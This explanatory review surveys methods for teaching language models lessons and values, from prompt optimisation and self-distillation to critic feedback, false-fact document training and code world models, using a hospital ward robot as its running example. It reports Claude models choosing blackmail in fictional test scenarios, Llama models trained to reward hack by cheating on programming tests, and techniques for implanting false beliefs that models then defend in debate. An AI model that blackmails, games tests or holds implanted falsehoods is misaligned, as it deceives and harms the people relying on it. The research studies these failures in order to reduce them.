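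Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, using Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model. GRPO had 24,000 attempts per task.

| Task | Original instruction | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts GEPA used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| Checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
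| Getting outside help without revealing private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| Competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Other mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

On average, GEPA scored 54.9 and GRPO 48.9. In the second task, GEPA found its best instruction after 678 attempts, about a thirty-fifth of GRPO's total. GEPA used most of its attempts to score candidate instructions on the validation cases, and relatively few to learn new lessons. GRPO did better on competition mathematics, where practice may help more than short written advice.

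Another advantage of text is that it isn't tied to one model's weights. Agrawal and colleagues took the instructions developed with Qwen3 8B and gave them to GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, and its average score rose from 53.0 to 62.0. A hospital that replaced the robot's language model could keep the lessons.

However, a longer instruction isn't always better, because irrelevant sentences can disrupt one that worked before. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse, to find additions that would lower the score without contradicting the task. It added trivia to the instructions for a mathematics test, such as that honey never spoils. GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model began to copy the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in. Ordinary lessons will rarely do so much damage, since GEPA was searching for harmful additions.

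If the expert's two statements were part of the robot's instructions, the rewriting step could remove either of them. Suppose the fast route leads to a slip on 30% of wet-floor deliveries. The chance of five such deliveries without a slip is 0.7⁵, or 17%. If that happened, a new version of the instructions without the warning would look better on those five deliveries, because the fast route saves time. A large validation set makes this mistake less likely. The programmer could also have the model record the evidence beside each claim, for example "from the expert; 12 slips in 40 deliveries since", so that it can be weighed in later revisions.

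In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), a language model keeps its understanding of an environment's rules as text and uses it to predict the result of each action. This approach would test the causal claim more directly, because a wrong prediction counts against a particular rule, whereas a low score could have many causes.

If the score counts only speed and falls, the program will drop the conditional preference for quiet, because an instruction without it will score higher. To protect the preference, the programmer has to include it in the score or keep it in a part of the context that the program can't rewrite. Agrawal and colleagues started from short, general instructions, so their results don't show how often revision deletes a correct statement from an expert.

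### Training the model to do without the text

*Context distillation* moves the effect of a text, such as advice, into a model's weights. The same model serves as teacher and student, but only the teacher receives the advice. Training then makes the student's choices more like the teacher's.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, apply this idea to feedback on the model's own attempts. The student answers a question x, and the environment returns feedback f, such as an error message. The teacher then reads the question and the feedback and goes through the student's answer again. It doesn't write a new answer. At each position t it calculates how likely it would have been to write each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training minimizes

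Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

where π gives the model's probabilities for the next token and y₁ … yₜ₋₁ are the tokens the student has already written. The function KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q) measures how far the student's probabilities p are from the teacher's probabilities q, and is zero if they are equal. The program treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed during each step, so that the student moves toward the teacher and not the other way around.

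In one example, Qwen3-8B had to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Its answer included n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The teacher's probabilities differed from the student's mainly where the code set the end of the range. GRPO would have given every token of the answer the same credit.

The ward robot could learn from the expert in this way. Suppose the floor is wet, and the student gives the quiet route a probability of 30% and the fast route 70%. It takes the fast route and slips. The teacher reads the expert's comment that the fast route is dangerous on a wet floor, and gives the quiet route 90%. For this one choice the loss is

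0.3 ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1) = 1.03

Suppose the network has a score for each route, the probabilities are proportional to e^score, and training adjusts the scores directly with a learning rate of 0.5. One step then raises the quiet route's score by 0.32 and lowers the fast route's by the same amount. The probability of the quiet route rises from 30% to 45%, and the robot no longer needs to read the comment to get this benefit.

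Hübotter and colleagues tested self-distillation on 131 programming problems. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after self-distillation. Self-distillation reached GRPO's final result with a quarter of the attempts. It only slightly reduced the model's average score on four tests of other abilities, from 43.5 to 42.4, while GRPO reduced it to 41.8.

They also compared distilling feedback with leaving it in the context. On nine very hard problems, the model kept trying until it found a solution or reached 2,750 attempts. It succeeded in 53.2% of runs when it distilled the feedback as it went, and in 35.6% when it kept the feedback in its context, which filled up after about 1,000 attempts. When it retried without feedback, it succeeded in 41.5%.

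### Learning from a critic

A critic's comments are closer to expert statements than error messages are. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a large language model as the critic in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. The learner, Llama 3.1 8B, answered a question, read the critique and tried again. Training then made the learner more likely to give its good second answers on the first try.

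The program reinforces each second answer according to its credit, which is its reward minus the average reward of the first answers. If 20% of first answers are right and every second answer is right, each second answer gets a credit of 0.8. GRPO would compare the second answers only with one another and give them all a credit of zero, even though the critique has clearly helped.

In another version, the learner also practices predicting the critique. The table shows how often the learner solved three kinds of puzzles on its first try, without a critic:

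| Training | Who is lying? | Shortest path | Binary matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| GRPO without critiques | 37.3% | 38.5% | 12.5% |
| GRPO with critiques in the context | 35.2% | 38.4% | 95.0% |
| Learning from second answers | 80.2% | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Predicting critiques | 88.0% | 90.5% | 97.8% |

On two of the three puzzles, reading critiques during ordinary training did not improve the learner's first answer. The learner needed training designed to transfer the benefit to that answer. Gains were smaller in mathematics, where scores on one standard test rose from 52.6% with GRPO to 54.8% and 56.7%. Learning from second answers worked less well when Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with a statement that the answer was right or wrong, so the content of the critiques mattered.

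### What the student can get wrong

Distillation passes on the teacher's mistakes as well as its corrections. Hübotter and colleagues warn that a model may not learn from misleading feedback, and their method did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was probably too weak to use the feedback well. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that some common forms of self-distillation can settle on a worse policy even when the teacher gets more reward than the student, and proposes a different loss to prevent this.

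Feedback can also contain facts that the student cannot know when it must choose. Suppose the ward has two side doors, one of them locked at random each night, and a slower main corridor that is always open. After each delivery, the feedback includes which door was locked. The teacher reads this and picks the open door every time. The student can only guess, so if it learns to favor side doors as the teacher does, it will fail half the time. It would have done better to keep using the main corridor.

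As with any training on examples, whether the student learns the expert's two statements through distillation depends on which deliveries are in the training data. If every patient in those deliveries was asleep, the student may have learned to always be quiet, rather than only when patients are asleep. Later feedback can correct a false claim, as long as the robot still takes the fast route often enough to receive feedback on it.

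Developers can also distill a text written in advance into a model. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) does this with lessons that a model drew from its earlier solutions, and with detailed instructions for answering medical questions. *When Context Returns* (2026) tests such models without the text and with it put back. A hospital could also test its model with an altered text, such as one saying that patients on this ward prefer fast deliveries even at night. If the model ignored the change, the hospital could not correct the learned habit by telling the model something new.

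It may be best to also keep a written copy of the distilled lessons. In *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026), the program collects lessons from failed attempts in a playbook, which the teacher reads while training the student, so people can check what the model was supposed to learn. Hübotter and colleagues measured a small loss of old skills, but that result doesn't show how well a distilled lesson would survive later training on a different task.

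### Training on documents that treat a fact as true

A developer can also train the model on documents that present the expert's claim as fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, start with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model uses this description to plan and write news articles, textbook passages, research papers and other documents, and then revises them. The researchers train on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, the trained model brings up the claim in answers to unrelated questions.

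Slocum and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with 24 false facts. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The trained model used the false temperature in a program for a smart oven. It also took the higher temperature into account when answering questions that didn't mention it, about safety rules in commercial kitchens and the cost of maintaining bakery equipment. Weight-editing methods usually miss such consequences, and the one they tried also did poorly here.

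Putting a persuasive description of the false fact in the context worked about as well on these questions. But models that had only read the description often abandoned the fact when the researchers told them to answer from common sense and first principles, or had another model argue against it for four turns. Models trained on documents about the fact mostly kept to it, and some argued back. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to combine the two methods by training a model to treat any facts in its context as true. This worked better than the context alone, but the model still abandoned the fact under repeated objections more easily than one trained on documents about it.

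Training on documents was less reliable for facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text containing it. The expert's claim about slipping is plausible, so it should be easier to teach.

Holding firmly to a claim helps a learner only if the claim is right. Slocum and colleagues count it as a success when a model defends a false fact against good arguments in a debate, because they want to know how deeply training can implant one. A ward robot with the same firmness would keep avoiding the fast route after the hospital had replaced the floor. Unlike the models in those debates, which faced only arguments, the robot would have its own record of safe deliveries, and the debates don't show whether that record would change its behavior.

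### Teaching values together with their reasons

Slocum and colleagues didn't test preferences or values. Anthropic, the company that develops the language model Claude, has done so with its constitution, a document that describes the values Claude should have. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional situations in which an AI system can achieve its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of additional training and measured how often it then misbehaved:

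| Additional training | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 answers that avoid the unethical option in similar situations | 15% |
| Similar answers that also discuss the ethical reasons | 3% |
| The same with almost three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

Examples of the right action helped much less than examples that also explained it. The advice to users was the most efficient, since it needed only 1/28 as much text as the large set of answers in the row above. It was also the least similar to the test, because in the training examples the user had to make the decision. Claude had to rewrite the advice to fit the constitution more closely, because without this step misbehavior rose to 19%.

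Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. This cut the rate of blackmail in one scenario from 65% to 19%, although the documents and stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reward training, but that training also rewarded harmless behavior, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. The model also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what it thinks itself, which suggests that it had learned some of the material as facts about a character.

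For the ward robot, these results favor stating the reason along with the preference. If the expert explained that quiet deliveries let patients sleep, a model could work out that it should also turn off its warning beeper at night, which the preference about routes doesn't mention. But the constitution states broad values, and the experiments don't show whether a narrow preference with two opposite conditions would survive equally well.

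### When later rewards pull the other way

Reward training doesn't always support what the documents taught. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studied *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Earlier research had found that models that learn to reward hack can start to behave badly in unrelated situations, but that the bad behavior doesn't spread if the instructions during training describe the exploits as acceptable.

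Jose and Stastny tried to teach the same message beforehand. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents explaining that reward hacking helps developers find and repair flaws. Afterward the model described reward hacking favorably, even when challenged. They then rewarded it on 103 programming problems whose tests it could pass only by cheating.

Training on the documents increased misbehavior. On a combined measure, four models trained on them scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while five models trained without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that had the message in their context during reward training scored about as low as models that never learned to cheat. The message therefore reduced misbehavior when given as an instruction but not when taught through documents, although the model repeated it convincingly in both cases.

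Another set of documents did affect later learning. These documents claimed that models that exploit tests also prefer to judge actions by their consequences, an association the original model didn't have. After the same reward training, the model gave more answers that judged actions this way. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association that shapes later learning, but that the 200 million tokens they used couldn't override an old one. Ordinary text may already link cheating with bad character too strongly for that amount of new text to break the link. The researchers tested one model in one environment, and their documents may have strengthened the link by mentioning cheating so often.

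Other results are also mixed. According to Jose and Stastny's summary of OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the benefits of such documents often disappeared after reasoning training or in more realistic tests. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews several studies in which the effects lasted and others in which they faded. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that models tend to return to what they learned in their first and longest stage of training.

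On the ward, this could make one causal claim much harder to teach than another. "The new sealant on ward 3 gets slippery when wet" adds to what the model already knows, while "The fast route on ward 3 is safe when the floor is wet" conflicts with a lot of ordinary text about wet floors. A model could state the second claim correctly and still learn from its next few deliveries as if wet floors were dangerous everywhere. The experiments make this plausible, but they didn't involve physical causes, and none rewarded a model in an environment where a causal claim from its documents was false.

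### Translating the statements into code

A language model can also leave the learning to another program and only translate for it. The expert's statements would become two short pieces of code, which amount to these formulas:

chance of a slip = p[floor, route]

reward = d × delivered + q × (asleep and quiet) + h × (awake and fast) − c × slip

Each term in parentheses is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first formula leaves out parcel weight and everything else that the causal claim rules out, so the robot only has to estimate four values of p.

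The conditional preference requires q and h to be positive but, like any ranking, doesn't determine their size. The deliveries can't show how much the expert minds, so someone still has to ask her or fit the values to people's choices rather than let the language model make them up.

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) shows that a language model can write reward code that people can read and check, and that other programs can learn good policies from it. But the method uses an expert's demonstrations, not her sentences. *Reward-Zero* (2026) lists problems that remain when researchers start from language: the words may not match what the learner observes, the language model may add its own biases, and the learner may exploit flaws in the reward.

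Researchers have made more progress with code that predicts what will happen. In WorldCoder, as described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a language model writes a Python program that models how the world changes and what is rewarded. According to *Code World Model* (2026), the program improves through interaction with the environment. Other researchers start from written statements, as anyone translating an expert's statements would have to. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that Lehrach and colleagues turned game rules written in ordinary language into simulators that a planning program could use to look ahead.

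How much this helps depends on whether the code is right. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a planner tried out every sequence of three actions in a simulator before it acted in the real environment:

| How the program chose its actions | Score | Planning time per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with generated code that matched the environment exactly | 7.5 | 0.03 seconds |
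| A simple rule without planning | 5.0 | none |
| At random | 3.8 | none |
| Planning with a language model that predicted each next state | 0.0 | 86 seconds |

Planning with the generated code worked as well as planning with the environment itself. Planning with the language model's predictions did worse than not planning, although the planner could look only two actions ahead with them. Part of that failure was technical, because the planner treated any reply it couldn't parse as a prediction of no change.

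Code can also represent causes incorrectly. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) describes programs that three language models wrote to simulate a two-joint robot arm. All the standard methods produced code that moved the fingertip as if it floated freely, when its position depends on the joint angles, and this made planning worse. An expert could have ruled out this mistake by saying that the fingertip moves only when a joint turns. The paper's method has a language model propose several forms for the code, fits the numbers in each to recorded data and keeps the one that best predicts data not used for the fitting.

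The same procedure could correct the expert. Suppose that on a wet floor the fast route led to 20 slips in 50 deliveries with heavy parcels and 5 slips in 50 with light ones. A formula with separate rates for heavy and light parcels, 40% and 10%, makes this record about 560 times as likely as a formula with a single rate of 25%. Having one more number to fit accounts for only a small part of this difference. The program can then flag parcel weight as an apparent factor for the expert to review. The deliveries provide no such evidence against the expert's preference.

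Code also holds up better under further training than anything stored in the weights, since training another learner doesn't change it. If the robot's network loses the preference, a programmer can retrain it with the same reward. The main drawbacks are the work of linking each variable to a sensor and the computing time, since such systems repeatedly write, revise and run their simulators, according to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025).

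### A possible test on the ward

None of these experiments gave a model both a causal claim and a conditional preference and then measured how contrary trials and further training affected them. The ward would be a simple place to do this. Researchers could teach both statements by each method, leaving out some combinations, such as heavy parcels for patients who are awake, and test whether the robot handles those correctly. They could then replace the floor without telling the robot and count the safe deliveries needed until it rates the fast route as safe as it did before the expert spoke. Finally, they could train it on an unrelated job, such as scheduling, and repeat the tests.

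Bayes' rule gives a standard for the second test. In the earlier example, the expert's warning raised the odds that the fast route is dangerous on a wet floor to 4 to 1, and each delivery without a slip multiplied them by 0.7/0.9. After six safe deliveries, the odds fall below 1 to 1. A robot that drops the warning after one delivery trusts the expert too little, and one that still refuses the fast route after a hundred has stopped learning from its trials. No number of safe deliveries should override the preference, because a fast trip past a sleeping patient can go safely and still be the wrong choice.
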